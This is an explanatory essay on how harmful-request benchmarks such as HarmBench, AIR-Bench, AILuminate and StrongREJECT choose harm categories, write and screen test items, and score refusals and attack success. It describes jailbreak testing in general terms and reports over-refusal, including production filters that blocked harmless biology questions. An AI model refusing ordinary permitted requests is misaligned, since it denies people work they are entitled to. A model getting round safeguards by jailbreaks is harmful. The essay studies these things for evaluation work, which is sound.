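# How harmful-request benchmarks choose their example harms, and whether those choices track real risk

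## What a harmful-request benchmark measures and what counts as risk

A harmful-request benchmark is a fixed set of requests that an AI model should refuse, and a rule for scoring its answers. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. To check how well the training worked, a tester sends the model every request in the set, and a judge scores each answer. Research papers and product pages then report the resulting percentage as a measure of safety.

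*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks for AI safety in a broad sense and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. How well that share measures danger depends on which requests the benchmark includes and what counts as danger.

### From one request to a percentage

A harmful-request benchmark has items, a judge and a score. The items are the individual requests. The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as a refusal or as harmful. The score summarizes those decisions over all items. The benchmark's composition is the mix of harms among its items and the number of items for each harm.

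HarmBench, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built from 510 items, is a convenient example because so much later work reuses it. Its subjects include cybercrime, harassment, copyright violation, and chemical and biological weapons. Suppose one item concerns a financial fraud. The tester sends it to the model, either as written or wrapped in an attack, which is a technique for getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. The model writes a reply, and the test cuts it off at 512 tokens (word fragments). The reply then goes to the judge, in this case a second language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the job. The judge returns 1 if the reply does what the item asked for, or clearly tries to, and 0 if it does not. For a behavior $y$ and $N$ versions of the request $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, the attack success rate is the average verdict:

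$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply and $c$ is the judge. Averaging again over all the items gives the headline figure. HarmBench has 200 "standard" text items, so a single failure on the fraud item adds half a percentage point to the score on that part of the test, the same as a failure on any other item, whatever its subject.

The choice of judge affects a benchmark's results more than one might expect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gathered answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, which use different kinds of judges. One uses string matching, while others use a trained classifier or a general-purpose language model. String matching is the crudest method, since it only searches the reply for typical phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with such judges, changing the permitted length of the reply could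 shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. They also tested existing judges on awkward cases, such as a reply that refuses at first and then complies, and found many of them unreliable.

Two evaluations that use the same benchmark name can run different tests. HarmBench is one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that launched with five benchmarks and 24 models (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*). According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, the leaderboard sends the items directly and grades the replies with its own classifier, while the original evaluation applies attacks to the items and uses a judge built for the benchmark. Two "HarmBench scores" for the same model may therefore differ considerably without either being wrong.

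### Refusal rate, attack success rate and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of items the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share on which the judge finds that the model gave the harmful answer. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a rambling, irrelevant reply is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker. A reply can also sound cautious while still containing something usable, which is why *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) grades refusal and usable harmful detail separately. In that paper's experiment on 520 items, no reply that the judge classed as a refusal contained usable detail at the main threshold. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also uses two judges on the same replies, one for unsafe content and one for refusals.

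A model that refused every request would score perfectly on both measures but be useless. Evaluators therefore also need to measure over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. This requires a separate set of requests that the model should answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports the measures side by side. Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 94.67% of the model's replies did not facilitate the harm. This "harmless response rate" is more generous than a refusal rate because it also counts safe redirections. The model over-refused 0% of the matching set of benign requests. Those figures are for the model as programmers access it, with no added instructions. With the standing instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app, the same model's figures were 99.53% and 0.34%.

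Neither setup included the separate filters that Anthropic places around its models in production, which can greatly affect over-refusal. Without added instructions, the earlier Claude Fable 5 wrongly refused about 0.01% of benign items. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but gave only their overall trigger rate, which was less than 5% of sessions on average. The two numbers have different units, and many of those triggers were presumably correct, but the 0.01% excludes any harmless request that a filter blocked, such as a scientist's question about biology. Two months later, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

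### What a model knows, what it will say, and whether it matters

Concluding from a low attack success rate that a model is not dangerous conflates three separate questions: whether the model contains dangerous information, whether it will output that information, and whether the output would change what happens in the world.

A model's dangerous knowledge has to be tested separately from its refusals. Microsoft's model leaderboards for customers list HarmBench alongside WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which scores how accurately a model answers questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model can score high on WMDP and still refuse nearly every request in HarmBench. Anthropic also separates the two, reporting them in different chapters of the same document. It used dedicated capability tests, not refusal figures, to judge that the model underlying Fable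 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

HarmBench measures a model's willingness to comply, so an attempt to comply counts as a success for the attacker even if the content is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to keep a model's competence out of its safety score. The copyright items are an exception, because the judge checks whether the model reproduced the protected text. The largest models did worse on these items, probably because smaller ones could not recite the text even when they tried to comply. Whenever a judge rewards detail, a low harm score can likewise reflect either good training or an inability to write a detailed answer. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around U.S. crime, considers both explanations for small models. Refusals were the main reason for the low score of Gemma-2B, the model it checked,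 but the score alone could not have shown this.

The consequences of an answer also depend on its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could have achieved without it. If a search engine would have supplied the same answer, the model's compliance changes little. In its child-safety tests, Anthropic found that the model sometimes gave more specific information than it should have, but argued that this would not meaningfully help an abuser because protective literature already contains information at that level of detail. Others could dispute that judgment, but it is about the world outside the model, which the share of items refused doesn't measure.

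### The components of risk

Safety engineers usually define risk by combining how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be, and Yu and colleagues urge AI testers to do the same. For misuse of a model, it helps to split the likelihood further, which leaves four components:

- prevalence: how often people make this kind of request in real use
- compliance: the chance that the model gives the harmful answer
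- uplift: how much the answer adds to what the person could have done anyway
- severity: how much damage follows if the harm occurs

Expected damage is, very roughly, the product of all four. A harmful-request benchmark estimates compliance, and only for its own items under its test conditions. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 benchmarks also distinguished levels of severity, but only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels chosen.

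A single percentage leaves out how common a request is, how much the model's answer helps, and how much damage could result. Requests for a cruel message to humiliate an acquaintance are presumably common, but the uplift is close to nil because people can be cruel without help, and the damage, though real, falls on one person. Serious requests for help with a biological weapon will be very rare, and most of the people making them would fail whatever the model told them. But if an answer gave someone capable of using it the information they lacked, the damage could exceed the combined damage from every cruel message the model ever wrote.

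A benchmark might have 200 items, including 20 on harassment and 20 on biological weapons. If one model complies with ten of the harassment items, another complies with ten of the weapons items, and each refuses everything else, both have a 95% refusal rate, but nobody who saw the transcripts would call them equally safe.

Reporting each category separately helps only partly, because it still leaves out prevalence, uplift and severity, and each score rests on fewer items. Suppose a third model refuses all 20 weapons items. Even if those items were a random sample of all such requests, which they are not, the result would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%. That uncertainty is tolerable for cruel messages, but whether a model fails on 0% or 14% of weapons requests is most of what one wants to know.

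A milder version of this problem appears in published results. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 1.67 points lower than that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail meant to reduce harm. Many of these replies actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still flagged them. The overall rate alone makes the newer model look less safe, and it would have been the same if the drop had come from weapons requests instead.

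### Who relies on the scores

Developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish scores when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI built the underlying test from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, because its older tests had become relatively saturated, with models scoring too close to the top to show much further progress.

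Researchers use the scores to compare defenses. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses, and reported that their own training method cut the success rate of one strong attack to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta. This kind of comparison requires relatively little of the items, because both models are tested on the same set and the only question is which one resists better.

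Microsoft uses HarmBench to represent model safety on its leaderboard for buyers, and tells customers they can use the attack success rate to identify the safest model at a given level of quality. The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading here, because Microsoft sends the items without any attack. But Microsoft concedes in the leaderboard's documentation that no single public benchmark represents the full safety of a system, and that the design of many benchmarks doesn't match the risk they are supposed to capture.

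Regulators have begun to set pass marks for refusals. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), has been in force since November 2025. Its reference method has assessors draw at least 300 questions that a model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. If the first set has 300 questions, the model can answer any 15 of them and still meet the mark.

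### What "tracking real risk" could mean

Whether benchmarks track real risk has no single answer, because the phrase has at least three meanings.

Tracking real risk could mean matching the frequency of misuse. A good benchmark would then mirror what people actually ask for, and its failure rate would estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says its own test does not do this. It took the items from real conversations but chose them for difficulty, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing difficult items is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but readers cannot turn the resulting score into a number of incidents.

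Tracking real risk could also mean matching expected damage, so that a model with half the score does half the harm. This is far more demanding because it requires all four components. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has validated the scale against real outcomes. Matching expected damage also conflicts with matching frequency. Biological weapons would hardly appear in a benchmark that reflected everyday misuse, but they might take up nearly all of one that reflected expected damage.

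The most modest meaning is ranking models correctly: whichever model scores better really is the safer one, even if the size of the gap means nothing. Several recent papers approach this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) models the chance that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ as

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

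where $\theta_m$ is the model's underlying safety, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An item that every model refuses contributes nothing to a ranking, however alarming its subject. This is a practical problem for HarmBench, which Stanford AIMS lists as saturated.

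The equation also assumes that safety is a single quantity, so that models can be ranked from less safe to more safe. The two imaginary models above can't be ranked this way, because one is lax about harassment and the other about weapons. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests this assumption for HarmBench by checking whether a single underlying ability is enough to explain which models pass which items. If more than one ability is needed, the ranking can depend on how many items of each kind the benchmark's designers happened to include.

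## Where the categories of harm come from

Benchmark designers need a list of harms before they write any items. They usually borrow one from the usage policies of AI companies, from laws, from a standards body, or from specialists in a single threat such as terrorism or suicide, and many combine these sources. The choice of source affects which harms are on the list and, less obviously, how many items each harm gets.

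All of these sources list harms that somebody has already recognized. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of 210 benchmarks, or 81%, as testing only predefined, known risks. Only 72 came with an explicit statement of their blind spots, so a designer who borrows a list will often pass on its gaps without disclosing them.

### Company usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that prohibits particular uses of its models. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark discussed below, three well-known test sets (HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench) include categories taken from company policies. So does StrongREJECT.

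Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, went through the policies of 30 developers line by line and found 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six. Misinformation or disinformation appeared in 26 policies, as did harassment or abuse. Child harm or child sexual abuse material appeared in 21, medical advice in eight, weapons in seven, and content that promotes eating disorders in only four.

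More policies explicitly prohibit misinformation than child abuse material, which Klyman takes as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. That may be true, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they include only explicit mentions and all 30 policies also prohibit anything illegal. Child abuse material is a crime almost everywhere, so a company can rely on that general clause to ban it, whereas most misinformation is lawful and has to be named to be banned. The figures therefore probably overstate how little companies care about weapons and child abuse.

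However, a general clause against "anything illegal" doesn't help a benchmark designer who copies the named categories. It gives the designer very little to write items about, and harms that a company covered only with that clause can be left off the list.

Policies also reflect what a company sells. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was the only one of nine developers in a related study to name non-consensual nudity. Eleven Labs, whose main model produces audio, prohibited tricking people into revealing passwords. Klyman suggests this rule may be a response to voice-cloning scams. A benchmark designer who read only the policies of text-model companies could miss both harms.

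Policies also prohibit things that have little to do with danger. Klyman found that 16 of the 30 developers barred customers from using their models to build a competing service, and six more barred them from training other models on the outputs. Such restrictions are still normal. For example, OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarifies both restrictions on training rival models and protections for children and teenagers. Anyone turning such a policy into a benchmark has to separate the commercial rules from the safety rules by hand.

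### Laws and regulations

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a related study, combined companies' lists with governments' lists in a single taxonomy. The researchers used 16 policies from the nine developers and eight government documents: the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, the 2023 US executive order on AI, and five sets of Chinese rules. They read every line by hand because language models might have invented categories. They merged prohibitions that differed only in wording and kept the rest separate. For example, OpenAI and Google both restricted unqualified legal, medical and financial advice, so those became shared categories. Only Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned accounting and government services, so those got their own categories. This produced 314 specific risks, which the researchers grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four.

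Governments list fewer risks than companies do. The EU documents mention 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven. Much of the rest comes from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims. Government documents also tend to be general. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives models encouraging self-harm as an example of a risk that worries companies and academics but is too specific for many government lists to address.

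Laws include some harms that companies leave out. The US order warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights or worsen their jobs, which none of the company policies mentioned. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 2024 taxonomy still includes the category. This category is hard to test with a harmful-request benchmark because an employer who uses AI to monitor staff causes the harm over months, and there may be no single request that the model should have refused.

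China's rules are much more specific. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address, including ethnic hatred, gender discrimination and subverting state power. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* calls it censorship to force companies to avoid some of these, such as "damaging state interests". A law can therefore list something as a risk because it threatens a government, even if it threatens nobody else.

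Companies' lists are not independent of the law either. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two companies in the study that serve mainland China, cover more than 90% of the risk categories in China's main regulation on generative AI. A policy and a law may therefore list the same danger only because one was based on the other.

### From 314 categories to 5,694 items

*AIR-Bench 2024* turned this taxonomy into a test of 5,694 items, with roughly 15 to 30 for each of the 314 specific risks. Since each risk gets a similar number of items, a subject's weight in the test depends mostly on how many of these risks it includes.

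Of the four top-level groups, system and operational risks have 38 categories, societal risks 52, content safety 79, and legal and rights-related risks 145. The last group is so large because the researchers made most of its categories by combining lists. They paired three kinds of discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, which gave 60 categories. Pairing privacy violations with types of sensitive data gave another 72. Weapons have only six categories. At the average of about 18 items per category, privacy and discrimination would together get around 2,400 items, and weapons about 110.

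Privacy and discrimination get 22 times the attention of weapons, though nobody decided that they deserve it. The researchers reasonably wanted to cover every term that appeared in a policy and to make evaluators think about privacy risks tied to different kinds of data. The weapons category would have grown in the same way if they had combined each type of weapon with each stage of acquiring one. Readers can avoid this imbalance by looking at the categories one at a time, but it affects an average over all the items.

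*AIR-Bench 2024* reports that the broadest earlier benchmark covered 71% of the categories in the AIR-Bench taxonomy. That means 32 of the 45 categories at the taxonomy's second most detailed level, not 71% of its 314 specific risks.

The finding shows that earlier designers missed a good deal of what companies and governments prohibit. It is much less clear that they missed 29% of the danger, because the percentage gives equal weight to all 45 categories, which include both offensive language and child sexual abuse. One category, "disrupting social order", comes from Chinese rules and the policies of Chinese companies, and covers things like subverting state authority. A benchmark that left it out would score lower on coverage, though many people would consider it better.

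### The MLCommons list

Standards bodies try to produce a list that everyone can share. The main example is MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that was already known for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, set out a taxonomy of 13 hazards. They gave priority to hazards that met at least one of three criteria:

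- the harm is widely and internationally recognized as illegal
- it poses particularly heightened risks to society
- it poses particularly heightened risks to individuals

For illegality, they pointed to the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice, a template for countries rebuilding their legal systems. This is a sensible guide to what most of the world agrees is a crime. The other two criteria leave far more to judgment, since "heightened" has no threshold.

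Version 0.5 had items for only seven of the 13 hazards: hate, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, the sexual exploitation of children, and three broad groups of crimes (violent, nonviolent and sexual). Criminal law already covers most of the hazards in this first test. The team postponed specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Yet it had given election misinformation as an example of heightened risk to society, and the exposure of private information as an example of heightened risk to individuals.

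The MLCommons list also drew more on earlier work than its criteria suggest. Over ten weeks, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and at least ten sets of community guidelines from technology companies' trust and safety teams, and interviewed 12 civil society experts. That makes major omissions less likely, but it also makes the list's resemblance to other lists weak evidence that any of them is right.

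*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which added the postponed hazards and placed elections under specialized advice, for a total of 12 hazards. Five are physical, such as violent crimes, and five are nonphysical, such as defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual", and a company can leave them out if they don't matter for its product. Version 1.0 has two sets of 12,000 items, one for practice and a confidential one for official grades, each with 1,000 items for each hazard.

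The advantage of equal shares is that no hazard has only a handful of items. By the calculation used earlier for 20 weapons items, a model with a perfect score on 1,000 items could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, compared with about 15% for the 18 items in a typical AIR-Bench category.

But the shares are equal only because of where the designers drew the boundaries. Cybercrime falls under the nonviolent crimes hazard, together with fraud, theft, drug offenses, illegal firearms and labor trafficking. If the main groups within that hazard split the items evenly, cybercrime would get about 170. Biological weapons share their 1,000 items with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and large explosives. Specialized advice also has 1,000 items, and a model can pass those by adding a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is accurate. Criminal codes generally attach heavier penalties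 to worse offenses, but AILuminate, which takes many of its subjects from criminal law, gives all 12 hazards the same weight.

Ghosh and colleagues distinguish hazards, or potential sources of harm, from risk, and they write that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm." An AILuminate grade is therefore a poor basis for claims about how much damage a model will do, even if the benchmark works as intended.

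The list has been stable since. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), but in mid-2026 MLCommons still described the safety benchmark as v1.0, with the same 12 hazards. By then it had also released a draft benchmark that uses the 12 hazards to test jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes ongoing work on tests for AI agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites MLCommons' grades as evidence that frontier models do well on safety under normal conditions and worse under attack.

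Other benchmark designers have also started to adopt the taxonomy. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, uses it to stay compatible with others' work, while noting that many organizations still have their own definitions. Compatibility is a good reason to share a list, since it lets people compare results, but it doesn't show that the list suits Arabic speakers. Vidgen and colleagues wrote the original for adults chatting in English in Western Europe and North America, and warned that it might not work equally well in other languages.

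### Specialists in one threat

People who work on a single threat can see distinctions that are missing from a general list. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons hired Brainstorm Solutions, a company that grew out of a psychiatry lab at Stanford. The company's clinicians developed a method that starts from the level of suicidal ideation in the request, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. Annotators can then consider how much danger the person asking seems to be in when they judge a reply. A non-specialist annotator with only a rule against encouraging self-harm might well approve a reply that a psychiatrist would find alarming.

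Specialists have produced similar work on other threats. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, has a taxonomy for that field, and SOSBench focuses on hazardous scientific knowledge.

A specialist's list leaves out everything outside the specialty. Using several specialists easily fixes that, but combining their lists is harder because the lists have no common scale. A psychiatrist can say which replies to a suicidal person are worst, but has no special insight into whether suicide should get more items than cyberattacks. Giving each specialist an equal share of the items would be as arbitrary as giving each of MLCommons' hazards 1,000 items.

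### Do policies point to the right dangers?

The same subject can have a very different standing in different lists.

| Subject | Usage policies that name it, of 30 (Klyman) | Categories in *AIR-Bench 2024*, of 314 | Items in AILuminate 1.0, of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 26 | 11 | part of nonviolent and sex-related crimes |
| Privacy | 21 | 72 | 1,000 |
| Discrimination | 21 | 60 | no category of its own; hate has 1,000 |
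| Weapons | 7 | 6 | 1,000 for indiscriminate weapons; firearms are part of nonviolent crimes |

The position of weapons in the first two columns would surprise a threat analyst, who would start by asking who wants to cause harm, what they lack, and how bad the result would be if they got it. Companies have other concerns when they write a policy. More than 40 of the 127 prohibited uses that Klyman found involve potentially illegal content, which he connects to developers' wish to reduce their liability. He also argues that policies shift responsibility for misuse from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licenses required users to cover Meta against claims arising from their use of the model.

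Liability and danger often go together, but not always. A model that defames a living person creates an identifiable victim who can sue. If it gives someone partial help with a biological weapon that they never manage to build, there is no victim and perhaps no lawsuit, although the expected damage may have been far greater.

Policies also change for reasons unrelated to danger. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. The AIR taxonomy covered both the old and new versions of the policy, but a designer who had used only the new one would have had one fewer reason to include military uses.

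Companies do publish documents that are closer to a threat analyst's view, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework. These cover dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and what the company should do if a model has them. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* leaves them out because they guide decisions about releasing models and don't prohibit users from doing anything. This makes the companies' lists easier to compare with laws, but it also means that neither the taxonomy nor the benchmark that follows it draws on the documents in which companies say most about catastrophic misuse.

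Usage policies do have advantages as a source of harm categories. They are public, so anyone can check where a category came from, whereas a threat analyst's list may be confidential or depend on one person's judgment. They are also legally binding, and a company that runs its own service can suspend people who break the rules. Some prohibitions also seem to come from experience, since a company sees misuse of its own service that outsiders don't. Eleven Labs' rule on passwords and Stability AI's rule on non-consensual nudity both fit the ways people could abuse those companies' products.

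The point about publicity seems right. Enforcement is less impressive in practice. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and a company that releases a model's weights publicly often can't see how people use the model. The same secrecy weakens the argument from experience, because although some categories surely come from observed abuse, an outsider reading a policy usually can't tell those from the ones the lawyers added.

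Whether a usage policy is a good source of harm categories depends on what the benchmark is for. Developers often train their models to follow their usage policies. For example, the risks that Meta tried to reduce in training Llama 2 correspond to the prohibitions in its license. For a benchmark that tests whether such training worked, the policy is the obvious source of categories. For one that measures how dangerous a model is, a policy is still a decent first list of subjects, but it gives almost no guidance on how many items each subject should get or how much a failure should count. Some designers still base severity levels on usage policies. Yu and colleagues credited 14 benchmarks with a principled basis for their severity levels, and they accepted usage policies as one such basis, along with earlier research and industry standards.

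## How individual test requests are written, screened and reused

A category such as fraud or weapons could cover thousands of different requests, but a benchmark may include only 20. The people who write and screen those requests therefore decide much of what the category tests. Benchmark developers can write requests themselves, pay crowdworkers to probe a model and keep what the workers type, have a language model generate requests from examples, or copy them from older datasets.

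Many benchmarks combine these methods. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviewed 13 sets of requests for malicious code and found that the most common design starts with handwritten requests and multiplies them with templates. MalwareBench's designers, for example, applied 11 jailbreak methods to 320 handwritten requests to produce 3,520 items. This tests whether a model still refuses when a request is phrased differently, but it doesn't add new harms.

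### Who writes the items

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public datasets on language model safety from June 2018 to December 2024. About half (70) were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few came from people's natural use of chatbots. The review also covers tests of social bias and ethical judgment, so the proportions for harmful requests alone may differ.

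Writing test requests by hand gives researchers control over every word, but they usually have to guess what a criminal would ask. A machine-learning researcher probably doesn't know where fraudsters get stuck, though a fraud investigator may.

Experts help, but they don't always agree. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who had worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm in their own field, and that he had needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to get enough agreement. Li and colleagues note that designers often set a minimum level of agreement between raters and exclude borderline cases. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the requests that a model would probably find hardest to judge.

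Crowdworkers' requests come closer to real use because the workers can react to what the model says. In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers acted as a red team, trying to provoke harmful answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that these are whole conversations that nobody had filtered into distinct, clear and answerable questions. The workers' motives also differed from those of real attackers. Unlike a fraudster, who needs an answer that works, a crowdworker can stop once the model says something shocking.

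Some researchers hire professionals to write test requests. For *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), staff at a company called Alice.io wrote two sets. The paper reports that the annotators who reviewed the material had access to mental health support and could skip any item that distressed them. Letting annotators skip items is humane, but a dataset could lose some of its most disturbing content if nobody else reviews the skipped items.

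### Generating items with a model

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests from 2023, is an early and much-copied example of using a language model to generate test requests. Its creators wrote 50 requests by hand, then showed five of them, drawn at random, to an "uncensored" version of the open model Vicuna and asked for ten more. They repeated this step to produce the rest of the set. They presumably chose an uncensored model because one with ordinary safety training might have refused.

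Although there are more than two million ways to choose five requests from 50, every group draws on the same 50 ideas. Apart from these examples, the model's only guidance about what to write was what it had learned in training. The procedure did not compare the results with real misuse or assess how much damage an answer could do. Unsurprisingly, the finished set is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 items. *Intent Laundering* (2026) also found that the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench is unrealistically incriminating.

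Young and Moody list AdvBench as handcrafted, but only the 50 starting requests were. The mistake is understandable, because the method is described in an appendix. Still, anyone who relied on the label to trace where the requests came from would think that people had come up with 520 separate requests.

Generation can also produce items that don't belong in a harmful-request benchmark. In other datasets, Souly and colleagues found a medical question that was unanswerable because it left out the symptoms. They also found a question about a drug product that is legal in many places, so a model that answers it hasn't necessarily failed.

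Later designers have automated more of the process. For CySecBench, one OpenAI model listed 657 terms related to cyberattacks, a second turned them into requests, and two more filtered and rephrased the results. The resulting set of 12,662 items is the largest of the 13 in Young and Moody's review. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), language models write both the requests, based on a definition of each harm, and the grading rubric for each request. If a request and its rubric rely on the same mistaken idea of what makes an answer dangerous, the rubric won't expose the error in the request.

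Two of the malicious-code sets have a firmer link to actual misuse. MCGTest's 406 items are based on 21,959 malicious-code repositories on GitHub and 129 examples of malicious code written by language models. Scam2Prompt starts from known scam websites. A program writes innocent-looking programming requests based on them, and security services that track malicious web addresses check what the tested models produce. Young and Moody say Scam2Prompt is the only one of the 13 sets whose construction depends on an external check of this kind. These methods show that the harm exists, but the requests are still reconstructions. The same approach would be difficult for harms that leave no public record.

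### How StrongREJECT screened its items

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to compare jailbreaks. They thought many published jailbreaks seemed more effective than they were, partly because the test requests were poor. They wanted requests that a model would normally refuse and whose answers a judge could check.

The benchmark draws its categories from the usage policies of five providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepInfra. Each category had to be prohibited by all five, and current models had to refuse requests in it. Six qualified: illegal goods and services, nonviolent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content.

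The rule established that every provider banned something in each category, but did not establish that every provider banned each individual item. For nonviolent crimes, Souly and colleagues rely on general clauses about obeying the law for some providers. For sexual content, the passage they cite from Meta's policy covers illegal distribution to minors and sexual solicitation, while the one from Anthropic's covers sexually explicit content in general.

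Souly and colleagues then wrote new items, generated some with language models, and put the older datasets through five steps:

1. They removed categories such as lobbying and politics, because models almost always answered those requests without a jailbreak.
2. They removed near-duplicates. A program went through the requests from longest to shortest and kept one only if its meaning was sufficiently different from those already accepted.
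3. They sent the remaining requests to nine models from different developers and removed requests that the models readily answered. A program looked for standard refusal phrases, and the researchers examined the apparent non-refusals by hand.
4. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the surviving requests into the six categories.
5. They read what was left and removed anything vague, badly posed or unanswerable, along with requests whose answers would reveal dangerous information that was proprietary or obscure.

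Only 92 of the 1,311 requests in the older datasets reached the final set, including 25 of AdvBench's 520. This was partly because many requests were of poor quality, but the screening also removed clear requests that models were willing to answer or that duplicated others. Souly and colleagues added 221 new requests, which brought StrongREJECT to 313.

The refusal requirement is useful for testing jailbreaks, because if a model would answer a request without one, its answer doesn't show whether the jailbreak worked. But the requirement also makes the benchmark a poor way to discover what models wrongly allow, because the screen would have removed any request that exposed a gap in their training. For the test described earlier, OpenAI instead collected conversations that its models had handled badly. The same model could therefore get very different scores on the two tests.

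For every item, someone with internet access but no expertise also had to be able to write a top-scoring answer in under an hour. This makes grading easier because graders can check the facts. It also reduces the information hazard, the danger created by publishing true information. Researchers who study jailbreaks often want to publish the replies they obtain, and Souly and colleagues reasoned that this would do little harm if anyone could already find the same information. They also avoided details of child abuse, sexual abuse, animal abuse, torture and murder, so that other researchers wouldn't hesitate to share their results.

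This was a responsible choice for a public dataset, but it means that even on severe-sounding subjects in the violence category, such as terrorism and the intentional spread of disease, the benchmark can include only requests that a layperson could answer in an hour. A capable attacker could presumably answer those too. A low attack success rate on them is some evidence that a model recognizes the subject, but much weaker evidence that it would withhold the hard-to-find information that such an attacker lacks.

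A designer can also keep the test items secret. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests biology requests, publishes only digital fingerprints of its items, so that approved researchers can verify a copy without the text becoming public.

### What HarmBench did about search engines

HarmBench also takes into account what people can find online, but treats easy searchability as a drawback. Mazeika and colleagues started by having GPT-4 summarize the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of the researchers then wrote requests by hand that they believed would violate laws or widely held norms. When they reviewed the candidates, they considered whether a model's help would add anything to what a person could do with a search engine.

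Mazeika and colleagues kept some requests that a search engine could answer, because developers may want their models to refuse those too. They only made sure that answers to a substantial part of the benchmark were harder to find by searching. That part consists of 100 "contextual" items, which come with a passage of text, and 110 items that come with an image. The 200 standard items have neither, and they modeled these on AdvBench and on the requests from TDC, a 2023 red-teaming competition.

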